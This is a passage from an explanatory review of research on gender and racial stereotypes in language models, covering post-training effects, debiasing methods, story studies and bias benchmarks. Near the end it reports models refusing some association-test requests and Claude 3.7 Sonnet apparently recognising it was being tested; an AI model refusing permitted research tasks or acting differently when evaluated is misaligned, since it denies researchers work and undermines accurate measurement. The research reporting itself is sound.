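| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average of all occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model followed the corpus closely. Jobs with more women in Dolma also had more women in the model's texts, whichever prompt the researchers used. But women were scarcer in the texts than in the corpus in almost every kind of job, even administrative support, which includes secretaries and receptionists. The base model exaggerated the corpus's general tilt towards men more than the contrast between "women's jobs" and "men's jobs".

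Post-training reversed the tilt towards men. Women's share rose most in engineering and computing and least in construction and repair work, so the stereotype that manual labour is men's work weakened less than the same stereotype about engineering. In Instruct's texts, the average occupation was still 25 points from an even split between women and men, as far as in the Dolma corpus but often in the other direction. The figure was 35 points for the base model and 21 for SFT.

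Thaler and colleagues suggest that the post-training data caused the change. In the example answers for SFT, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male, a less lopsided share than in Dolma. In the answer pairs for Instruct, the better answers were more balanced than the worse ones, so training may have pushed the model away from stereotyped answers. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the model on different data. It also doesn't explain why a model would overshoot, since both sets of data still leaned male.

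Some of the jump between the base and SFT models may also come from the change in prompts. The base model got openings to continue, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the other two got requests, such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". The 8.5-point gap between Dolma and the base model is also uncertain, because the researchers measured the corpus by sentences and the model's output by whole texts.

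### Always choosing the likeliest word

Even a model that has learned a pattern perfectly can exaggerate it. Suppose 60% of the doctors in a corpus are men and, after "The doctor said", the model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. A separate step uses these probabilities to pick the word. If it always picks the most likely word, 100% of the doctors in the output will be men.

The alternative is to draw words at random according to their probabilities, which would give 60% men. Developers can choose something in between with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. It raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the share of men becomes:

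$$\frac{0.6^{1/\tau}}{0.6^{1/\tau} + 0.4^{1/\tau}}$$

The share is 60% at a temperature of 1, 64% at 0.7, 69% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

The method of picking words is probably not why women were so scarce in the base model's texts in the OLMo 7B study. Thaler and colleagues tried four methods, including plain random sampling, and the base model exaggerated the tilt towards men under all of them. The method and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. However, the lowest temperature they tried was 0.7, which would raise a 60% chance only to 64%. Two of the other settings only discarded unlikely words, which would leave both "he" and "she" available. The study therefore provides little evidence about low temperatures.

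### The OLMo 3 study

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested a newer model, the 7B version of OLMo 3, at four checkpoints. The first was the base model, and the others followed each round of post-training, which used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint wrote short life stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree, at four temperatures. The prompt gave the worker's gender in half of the 19,200 stories and left it to the model in the other half. Another language model then labelled each worker as male, female or neither. Its labels matched the stated gender in 90.5% of the stories where the prompt gave one.

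When the prompt left gender open, post-training made female characters more common. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character (the chance that a character is female divided by the chance that it isn't) were 2.31 times as high after the first round, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The share of women rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 40% of the characters in some job are women, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 3.14 gives odds of 2.09, which is a share of about 68%.

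Occupation affected a character's gender far more than post-training did. The odds that a character was female were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. To see how the two effects combine, suppose the base model makes 60% of its artists women. That figure is invented, but the ratios in the table are from the study.

| Occupation | Odds relative to artist | Women, base model | Women, after all post-training |
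|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 8.21 | 92% | 97% |
| Artist | 1 | 60% | 82% |
| Engineer | 0.23 | 26% | 52% |
| Programmer | 0.14 | 17% | 40% |
| Carpenter | 0.006 | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Half of the engineers are now women, but nearly all the carpenters are still men. The order of the jobs can't change in this table because the statistical model uses the same ratio for each occupation at all four checkpoints. But Gadhia and colleagues also report that male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to get a female character. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the language model overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics, and the gap grew with each round of training.

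The first increase, to 2.31, coincides with a change of prompt, as in the OLMo 7B study. The later rounds used the same prompt, but their estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the odds kept rising. The 95% confidence interval is 1.72 to 3.11 after the first round and 2.14 to 4.62 after the last.

OLMo 3 already overrepresented women before any post-training. For nearly all of 84 candidate occupations, its base model produced a higher share of women than labour statistics show, whereas OLMo 7B's base model produced a lower share than even its training corpus. It's unclear why the two differ, but the OLMo 3 prompt invited the model to make up details such as a name and gender, so the cause could be the prompt rather than the model.

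The post-training data don't explain the shift towards women either. Gadhia and colleagues checked the 2.1 million examples from the first round. Words for women, such as "she" and "mother", were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the occupations were about men. A model that copied these proportions would have written about more men. Word counts could miss a few examples that teach a model to avoid stereotypes, if the data contain any. The researchers did not check the data from the later rounds.

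This study's estimates imply that the odds of a female character were roughly two and a half times as high at a temperature of 0.2 as at 1.0, which is close to the effect of all the post-training. This could be because a low temperature exaggerates an existing lean towards women, but the study didn't test that explanation.

When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but changed those about women little, which left the men's stories ahead by about half a standard deviation. The stories also became less positive about everyone, though the drop was smaller for women. Gender had only a minor influence on how favourably a story presented its subject's social standing. In the base model, the difference between teachers and mechanics was about ten times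 the difference between women and men.

These results come from one family of small models, tested in English with two genders and 15 occupations. The researchers chose the occupations partly based on trial runs, which may have favoured jobs the model associated with women. They use the labour statistics only as a reference point and don't suggest that a model should match them.

### How early the preferences form

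Stereotypes can be measured through stories, but an older method is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to two ready-made sentences that differ in one word. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 780 checkpoints from several model families in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. One pair of sentences describes Italy as full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so 50% is neutral.

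The preference for stereotypes appeared very early. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% or so of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. The scores then stayed roughly level, and post-training hardly changed them. The model tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly if its words often occurred together in the corpus.

The researchers also looked inside small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They disrupted the preference by scrambling a model's internal representation of the word for the group, such as "Italy", then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where the preference came back. These places were nearly the same before and after post-training. Activity copied from the base model worked in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own activity, and vice versa. Only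 the strength of the preferences changed, and only slightly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

The two studies measured different things, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the large shift in OLMo 3's stories. A model can learn to write about female engineers and still give a stereotyped sentence a higher probability. Similarly, some chatbots reject a stereotype when asked about it directly but reproduce it in subtler tests.

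Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to deal with bias during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because they studied ordinary post-training, which isn't mainly meant to remove stereotypes. Changing the pretraining data didn't reliably help either. They compared models trained on 25 selections of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but it moved the race scores on the two tests in opposite directions. Models trained on five mixtures of the same two corpora all scored between 61% and 63.5% on one test, with no steady trend. However, nobody had designed these selections to reduce stereotypes, and Brunet and colleagues did reduce a stereotype in word embeddings by deleting carefully chosen articles.

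Post-training can also make a bias worse. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) gave OLMo 3 checkpoints a hiring task and found that age bias grew significantly during training on example answers, then hardly changed afterwards. The same stage removed a small effect in favour of Black applicants. It also improved the model's judgments more than any other stage, as the model began to give more weight to qualifications. The paper tested only one model.

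### Hard debiasing

Other researchers have tried to remove stereotypes on purpose. The best known early method is "hard debiasing", which Bolukbasi and colleagues developed for word embeddings. It has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction, $g$, from pairs such as "she" and "he".
2. Neutralise every word that should have no gender, by removing the part of its vector that lies along $g$ and stretching the rest back to length 1.
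3. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that they differ only along $g$. Any neutral word, such as "babysit", is then equally close to both.

The second step turns a word vector $w$ into:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

In the earlier toy example, "nurse" was (−0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction was (−1, 0). Removing the gender part leaves (0, 0.8), and stretching it to length 1 gives (0, 1). This changes the cosine of "nurse" from 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he" to 0.6 with both.

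Somebody has to decide which words should keep their gender. The researchers picked 218 words, such as "mother" and "queen", using dictionary definitions. They then trained a program to find similar words in the full vocabulary of 3 million, which brought the total to 6,449. The method treated all other words as neutral.

In the test with crowd workers, the share of stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6%. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Nissim and colleagues showed that the analogies are a poor measure, but the method also guarantees that "nurse" is equally close to "she" and "he". Performance on standard tests of word meaning barely changed. Equalising did erase some meaning, such as the fact that people can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

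### What remains after the gender direction is gone

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that hard debiasing mostly hides the bias. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The average cosine between an occupation's vector and the gender direction was only 0.08, so neutralising turns a typical occupation's vector by less than 5 degrees, and most words keep nearly the same neighbours.

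To measure the remaining bias, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words from the original embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They used a standard program, with no gender information, to sort the words' debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Guessing would give about 50%. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified their original gender with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

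They found the same problem in a version of GloVe that other researchers had trained to keep gender in a single number, which users could then delete. With that number gone, the classifier was still 96.5% accurate.

Some of the gender associations that remained were not stereotypes. The most gendered words included "training camp" and "teammates" for men, and "bra" and "breastfeeding" for women. Any good embedding will keep the sports words together because they are about the same subject. The experiments therefore show that a program can still work out a word's original gender association, but they don't show how much harm that would do.

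The method also achieved more than the word "lipstick" suggests. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that groups first names and searches for words unusually close to each group. After hard debiasing, the names still formed clearly male and female groups, but the program found far fewer significant associations for the most gendered groups.

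The leftover information is a serious problem for a hiring tool. Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé classifier could learn to prefer men from words that are merely associated with men, as Amazon's models did with "executed". Masking applicants' names leaves similar clues in place.

### Editing and retraining current models

Researchers can find a gender direction among a current language model's internal states, the vectors it produces while processing a text, even though the model has no single vector for "nurse" to neutralise. They face the same difficulty when they remove or reverse that direction.

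*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes experiments on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, that altered internal states to make the model favor words of the other gender. Adding a fixed vector to the state succeeded 93% of the time. But a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the altered state with 99% accuracy, compared with 78% from the unaltered state, apparently because the change was itself detectable. A new method that isn't limited to a single direction succeeded 99% of the time and cut the classifier's accuracy to 63%. It also removed some useful information, lowering a classifier's accuracy at identifying the person's profession from 56% to 50%.

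Removing one stereotype can also disturb others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods on ten models of up to seven billion weights. Two methods subtracted a bias direction from the model's internal states, as in hard debiasing. A third told the model in the prompt to avoid stereotypes. The fourth, BiasEdit, used a small extra network to calculate changes to the model's weights. Each method targeted bias about gender, race, religion or professions, and the researchers then measured all four kinds of bias.

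StereoSet gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is irrelevant. The main score is higher when a model prefers the relevant continuations to the irrelevant one and chooses the stereotype about half the time. Methods for reducing a particular bias significantly improved the score for that bias in only 20.6% of cases, and significantly worsened the score for other biases in 31.5%.

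BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotypes in 72.5% of runs, more than any other method. The instruction in the prompt did so in 45%, and the two subtraction methods in 42.5% and 35%. Random changes would reduce them about half the time, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. But its training used examples from StereoSet itself, which gave it an advantage. In one run, the model's ability to tell relevant from irrelevant continuations fell by more than 20%. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found faults in StereoSet, including spelling mistakes and supposed stereotypes that seem harmless.

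Newer methods try to reduce stereotypes with less damage to a model's other abilities. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) presents BiasUnlearn, a form of retraining that reduced stereotypes and changed the score for language ability by at most 1.4 points. It reports much larger losses in language ability for BiasEdit. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, trained a small add-on that switches on only when the input resembles a known stereotype. It reduced gender bias in three models with little effect on unrelated tasks. But a bias that works through innocent-looking words, such as "executed", might never trigger the add-on.

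*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) takes the opposite approach by strengthening something already in the model. The researchers asked a model yes-or-no questions about bias, then amplified the neurons (internal units) involved in answering them. Amplifying the neurons found with three questions about race and problem-solving was enough to make the model favour neutral answers over several other racial stereotypes too. This is encouraging, because a remedy that works only on the stereotypes its designers thought of will miss many others. As with BiasUnlearn and *Acmite*, though, the evidence comes from the people who developed the method.

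The easiest remedy is to ask the model to be fair, but this is unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several such prompts and found none that consistently stopped a model's biases from carrying over into its answers. Asking a model to correct itself can even make its answers worse. In *Self-Debias* (2026), the average score of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 9.5 points when it was prompted to do so, because it tended to produce justifications for its mistakes. A model trained to correct itself did not have this problem.

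More detailed instructions may work better. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) gave a model step-by-step procedures based on five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts the stereotype or thinking about the person as an individual. In the two best methods it compared, the model revised its answers using these procedures, after training in one method and without training in the other. The comparison used bias benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the procedures would make a model fairer when it writes a reference or rates a résumé.

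## How do stereotypes appear in what current models write?

Recent models rarely write openly sexist or racist sentences. Their stereotypes tend to appear in details the user didn't specify, such as a character's sex or the length of a career, and researchers usually have to compare hundreds or thousands of texts to see them. Most of the models tested date from 2023 to early 2026, and developers have since released newer ones, so the results are better evidence of which stereotypes to look for than of how often today's assistants produce them.

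### Résumés and reference letters

Douglas Guilbeault of Stanford and two colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical male and female names. The résumés presented the women as younger and less experienced than the men, according to *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Stanford's account of the team's 2025 *Nature* paper. When the researchers then asked ChatGPT to rate the résumés, it rated older men highest.

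Women looked younger than men across 1.4 million online images and videos, particularly in well-paid jobs, and nine language models showed a similar bias. Yet there is broadly no evidence of an age gap between employed men and women, according to the same account. As with the embeddings Garg and colleagues studied, the associations seem to follow how people picture workers more closely than who the workers are.

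The ratings are harder to interpret, because ChatGPT was judging careers it had made up. Employers usually prefer experience, so the women may have scored lower only because ChatGPT had given them less experience. Stanford's account suggests that screening tools could put older women at a disadvantage, but a real applicant's résumé contains her own jobs and dates, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT would mark down a woman with 20 years' experience. Harm is more likely when someone gives ChatGPT a woman's name and a job title, asks for a first draft of a résumé, and gets a more junior career than a man's name would have produced.

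Not all professional writing shows a clear gender gap. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* used paired prompts to get letters for men and women applying to train as orthopaedic surgeons. The letters did not differ significantly in length or in broad measures of language. They differed slightly in some types of word, including pronouns and words about helping others, but it's unclear whether anyone reading the applications would care. A letter-writing prompt may leave the model less to invent than a request for a whole career, which could explain the different results.

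### Stories about talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the opening of a story in which a talking animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three sentences about what happened next. The opening never indicated the animal's sex. They varied the animal (seven kinds), the destination (a farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, and ran each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories. A program identified which pronouns referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 200 stories.

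The animal was female in 513 stories and male in 9,673. The table's last column leaves out stories that didn't specify the animal's sex.

| Writer | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share where the animal has a sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
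| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The people were 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, who completed almost the same opening. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal. However, the readers' animals all went to the river, while the models' went to four places. In the river stories, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, so the gap there is a little under fivefold. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in those stories (31.6%). *The Pudding*'s readers may not be typical writers, though they clearly preferred male animals too.

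GPT-5.1 was no fairer than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. It wrote far more male animals and slightly fewer female ones. Temperature and destination made little difference overall, but the kind of animal made a large one. Cats accounted for more than half of the female characters. The dog was female in 19 of 3,400 stories, and the bear in 8 of 3,400.

Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher on the study by Finkley and colleagues, suggests in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that developers may be using "it", or no pronoun at all, to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and that this has almost eliminated female animals. The cat stories fit her hypothesis. People made cats female more often than any other animal, and in the river stories the models left the sex of cats unspecified 89% of the time, compared with 53% for people.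 People usually made dogs male, and the models left the sex of dogs unspecified less often than people did.

The comparison between models fits less well with the idea that neutrality displaces female characters. If it did, the most neutral models should have the most lopsided casts. Among the animals with a sex, OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and had the least lopsided cast, while Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 were the least neutral and had some of the most lopsided. Only Mistral was both very neutral and very lopsided. "It" is also an ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and people used it too, so how often the models use it isn't necessarily a result of post-training.

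Correcting one stereotype doesn't seem to correct related ones. Gadhia and colleagues found that the small version of OLMo 3 overrepresented women in life stories about human workers but made only 3.2% of the animals female. Developers have had years of complaints about male doctors and female nurses, but probably few about the gender of animal characters.

### StereoTales

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of open writing, collected about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each from 23 recent models. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 traits, such as "low income" or "woman", and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Native speakers translated all the traits and situations into ten languages. Three language models then read each story and recorded any other details about the character, including age, religion, job and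 education.

The researchers looked for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often. Their measure, called lift, compares how common trait $b$ is when the prompt fixes trait $a$ with how common it is overall:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 10% of all characters work in administrative support but 25% of the women do, the lift is 2.5. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. They asked 247 people in the UK to rate from 1 to 5 whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

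Le Jeune and colleagues found that all 23 models produced harmful pairs, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Every model tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, ten made rich characters Jewish at least twice as often as usual, and 14 gave characters from South or Central America little education. These patterns appear in models from competing companies, which suggests a common cause, such as similar training text.

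Compared with these, the classic gender stereotypes look rare. Three models gave women administrative jobs at more than twice the usual rate, and only one did the same for men and manual trades. But the twofold threshold misses some gender stereotypes. A probability can't exceed 100%, so if half of a model's characters are women, the lift for "woman" can't exceed 2. About 60% of the characters in GPT-5.4's stories were women, which limits the lift to about 1.7. Even if GPT-5.4 had made every administrative assistant a woman, the method would not have recorded a link from the job to the gender. It could still have found one in the stories where the prompt fixed the gender and left the job open.

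The total counts also need careful interpretation. Many of the harmful pairs have nothing to do with gender or race, such as conservatives being retired or asexual people being childless. Others, such as low income paired with little education, reflect real patterns, though they can still be insulting when a model repeats them in story after story. The raters all lived in one country and about 90% were white, so they may have missed stereotypes that are offensive elsewhere. The models that read the stories could have added stereotypes by guessing details, although checks in English and French found few invented ones.

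The stereotypes changed with the language of the prompt. About half of the harmful pairings a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. For example, the models linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages they associated with developing countries. Other stereotypes appeared in nearly every language. The models tended to portray administrative workers as women in all ten. A developer who tests only in English will therefore miss many of the stereotypes that people using other languages see.

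Le Jeune and colleagues also found that telling a model in the prompt not to use stereotypes reduced the number of harmful pairs, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### When the stereotype is in the request

A model's writing could also depend on who is asking. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each one in two styles. One style had features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other left out hedges and tag questions, and used "I" and plainer adjectives. Both versions then went to GPT-4 and three smaller models from Google, Mistral and Meta.

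Replies to the women's style were generally simpler, with shorter words and a lower reading level, especially for emails. GPT-4's replies to it, which the researchers examined most closely, were also less formal in all three types of document. The style did not affect how polite or confident the replies sounded.

More readable emails are not obviously worse. The researchers asked a language model which replies seemed more authoritative and competent, and it mostly chose replies to prompts written in the men's style, Van Koevering told Dunham (2026) in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*. They didn't ask any bosses or colleagues. In the paper's example, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" opens with a cheerful offer of help before the draft. If the measurements included such openings, some of the measured informality was in text the user wouldn't send.

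The models may simply have copied the user's style. To check, Van Koevering and Field calculated how well the complexity of a prompt predicted the complexity of the reply, and found that it explained at most 34% of the variation. That figure is a share of the variation among all replies, but Dunham reports it as mirroring accounting for no more than about a third of the difference between the two styles. Replies vary mainly for other reasons, such as what the email is about, so copying could explain all of the difference due to style even if it explained little of the total variation. A second, more direct test checked whether hedges and similar features carried over into GPT-4's replies and made them simpler. These features accounted for only part of the difference, and only on a few of the measures.

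The models also don't seem to have reacted to gender as such. When the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a man's or woman's name, the name had virtually no effect. In earlier research they cite, names did affect reference letters, which portrayed men as having more leadership potential. But those names belonged to the people the letters described, whereas here the name was only a signature.

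Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a small Llama model. The classifiers identified the prompt's style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%, and accuracy for both peaked at the same layer. But they also describe the two kinds of information as largely separate within that layer, which counts against their suggestion. A simpler explanation is that the model responds less formally to tentative requests, whoever makes them.

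That could still put women at a disadvantage on average, much as a neutral-looking rule can in indirect discrimination. The size of the disadvantage would depend on how women actually write to chatbots, which the experiment didn't measure. About 5% of the real prompts contained hedges and fewer than 1% contained tag questions, but GPT-4 was told to add several such features at once. Human raters also found the rewritten prompts somewhat less realistic than real ones.

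### Why models do so well on BBQ

Developers often measure stereotypes with multiple-choice questions, and by that measure the problem looks almost solved. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), from 2022, describes a situation involving people from two groups and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer. In an invented example, a man and a woman have both applied for a job repairing lifts, and the question is who was bad at maths. The options are the man, the woman and "not enough info". The last is correct because the description doesn't say. Other versions supply the missing fact.

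In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 chose "not enough info" for 98% of the ambiguous questions. Developers publish newer results in system cards, their reports on how they tested a model. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a BBQ score of 99.7%, according to Le Jeune and colleagues, who say GPT-5.4 is also near the top of the scale. Both models still produced harmful pairs in their stories.

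A model can answer every ambiguous question in BBQ correctly by declining to guess when the text doesn't give the answer. It can learn this rule in post-training without losing any of its associations between women and maths. The questions have also been public for years, so some may have ended up in training text. The high scores are still an improvement, since a model that answered "the woman" because of a stereotype would be both wrong and insulting. But they don't measure what a model does when it has to fill in a detail.

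A storyteller can't answer "not enough info" when the story needs someone to fix the lift, because readers will expect a name or a pronoun. In the animal stories, a writer could use "it" to avoid giving a character a gender, but that usually isn't possible with a human mechanic.

A model can also reject a stereotype and still apply it because some stereotypes appear only across many outputs. One story about a female secretary is unobjectionable, and the stereotype lies in the proportion of secretaries who are women across thousands of stories. A model that checked each story for sexism would find nothing to correct, and neither would people grading its answers one at a time during post-training. When Le Jeune and colleagues described the overall patterns to the models, the models' ratings of how harmful the patterns were broadly agreed with people's (a correlation of 0.62). On gender, the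 models were slightly stricter than people. Yet every model had produced patterns that it rated as harmful.

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked three older models how society views various groups, rather than about the models' own leanings. Two of them gave ratings much like those of human participants, with women highest for warmth, men highest for competence, and non-binary people lowest for competence. Those ratings may accurately reflect public opinion. It is more worrying that the models also portrayed bisexual and non-binary people more negatively in open-ended writing, when they had not been asked about society's views.

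### Word associations and forced choices

Psychologists call a bias explicit if people will state it when asked, and implicit if it shows up only in indirect tests, such as the reaction-time test that the Word Embedding Association Test is based on. Bai and colleagues adapted this distinction to chatbots and tested eight post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

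In one word association test, the model has to write one of two group labels next to each word in a list. When GPT-4 had to choose between "white" and "black", it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony". Choosing between "boy" and "girl", it put "boy" next to five of seven science subjects and "girl" next to five of seven humanities subjects.

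The score adds the share of each half of the list that follows the stereotype and subtracts 1:

$$\text{score} = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

A score of 1 means every word followed the stereotype, 0 means there was no overall lean, and −1 means every word went against it. GPT-4's answer for school subjects scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, and its answer for race scores 1. On average, the eight models showed a bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and the larger models tended to show more bias. On sexual orientation, however, the models leaned in favour of gay people, the group that usually suffers from the stereotype.

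These scores probably exaggerate the models' leanings. The instructions allow no neutral answer, so a model with only a slight preference still has to pick one of the labels. If it usually picks the likelier one, its answers can lean the same way throughout the list. The choices also aren't independent, because a model that has written "white" beside three pleasant words may continue the pattern. And "black" and "white" are also colours that have long symbolised evil and good, including in many texts with no people in them.

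Bai and colleagues therefore added a test in which the models made decisions. In one version, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. It was also more likely to recommend people with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for lower-status jobs, such as secretary, and people with white names for higher-status ones. Again, 19 of the 21 stereotypes had an effect, but the effects were weaker than in the word test. Here too, the models favoured gay candidates.

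This is closer to something a user might do, such as asking an assistant to divide up work among colleagues. But the model has to make a division with little to go on except names and profiles it has just invented. The test therefore mainly measures how a model breaks a tie, and any difference it finds could disappear once one candidate has better qualifications. Bai and colleagues found minimal differences between groups on an older benchmark of 70 yes-or-no decisions, where GPT-4 didn't have to rank one person against another.

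The word test does not reliably predict these decisions for every group. It detected no bias with Asian and Hispanic names, but people with those names were at a disadvantage in the decision test. An employer who used the word test to check a model would have missed that disadvantage.

### Dialect and race

An earlier experiment looked at dialect, which can signal people's race without their mentioning it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, and asked them to describe the speaker. The method comes from linguistics, where listeners judge one bilingual person reading the same text in two languages, so any difference in their judgments must be due to the language.

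Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) summarises the results, which were published in *Nature*. The models linked African American English to words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", which were common stereotypes of Black people in the Princeton surveys of 1933 and 1951. But when a prompt mentioned a Black person directly, the models tended to choose flattering words such as "intelligent" and "passionate". Larger models showed less open racism but more hidden racism. The models also gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death for murder.

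This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can pass a direct test and fail an indirect one, because the models could choose from many words and didn't have to divide good and bad ones between two races. The job and sentencing results are weaker evidence about real decisions. No court decides a murder case mainly on the defendant's dialect, and a model given evidence about the crime might give the dialect less weight. All the models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now old, so the results can't establish that current assistants behave the same way. They do show that removing names and any mention of race from a text doesn't always hide a person's race from a model.

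### Counting reasoning steps

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) used the length of this reasoning as a substitute for human reaction time. They told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, then gave it a name such as "Steve" and counted the tokens it used before answering. They ran ten such tests on five models.

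Four of the models generally used more tokens when the instruction went against a stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, and used more tokens for the stereotyped instruction in all the tests on race and gender. In the test on age, it used more when it had to link old people with pleasant words, as the others did. This difference may be because its training concentrated on race and gender.

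A longer chain of reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice. All five models also used more tokens to link insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, so the token count at least partly measures how unexpected an instruction is. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem*, which isn't about stereotypes, that reasoning models form an early guess about the answer and tend to reason for too long when later steps conflict with it. A stereotype could act as such a guess, but so could any familiar pairing of words.

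It is also unclear how much the written steps influence the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the steps barely affected a model's performance. In Lee and Lai's main comparison, the model followed an instruction about where to put each name, so the bias consisted entirely of extra computation, which a user would notice at most as a slightly slower reply.

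Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of its refusals came when the instruction followed the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6%, but 85% of its refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype. Across the models, nearly all refusals came in the tests that paired European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, so o3-mini refused to link African American names with pleasant words more often than with unpleasant ones.

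Claude's results may partly reflect that it could tell it was being tested. It mentioned the "IAT" (the Implicit Association Test, from psychology) in its reasoning in 16% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1 almost never did. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude mentioned the test more often when the instruction went against the stereotype, and it used fewer tokens in those cases.

### Does reasoning reduce the bias?

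If a model can detect a stereotype while reasoning, its answer might also change. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) applies Bai and colleagues' word association test to newer models, with and without reasoning. The table shows the average scores for 15 stereotypes.

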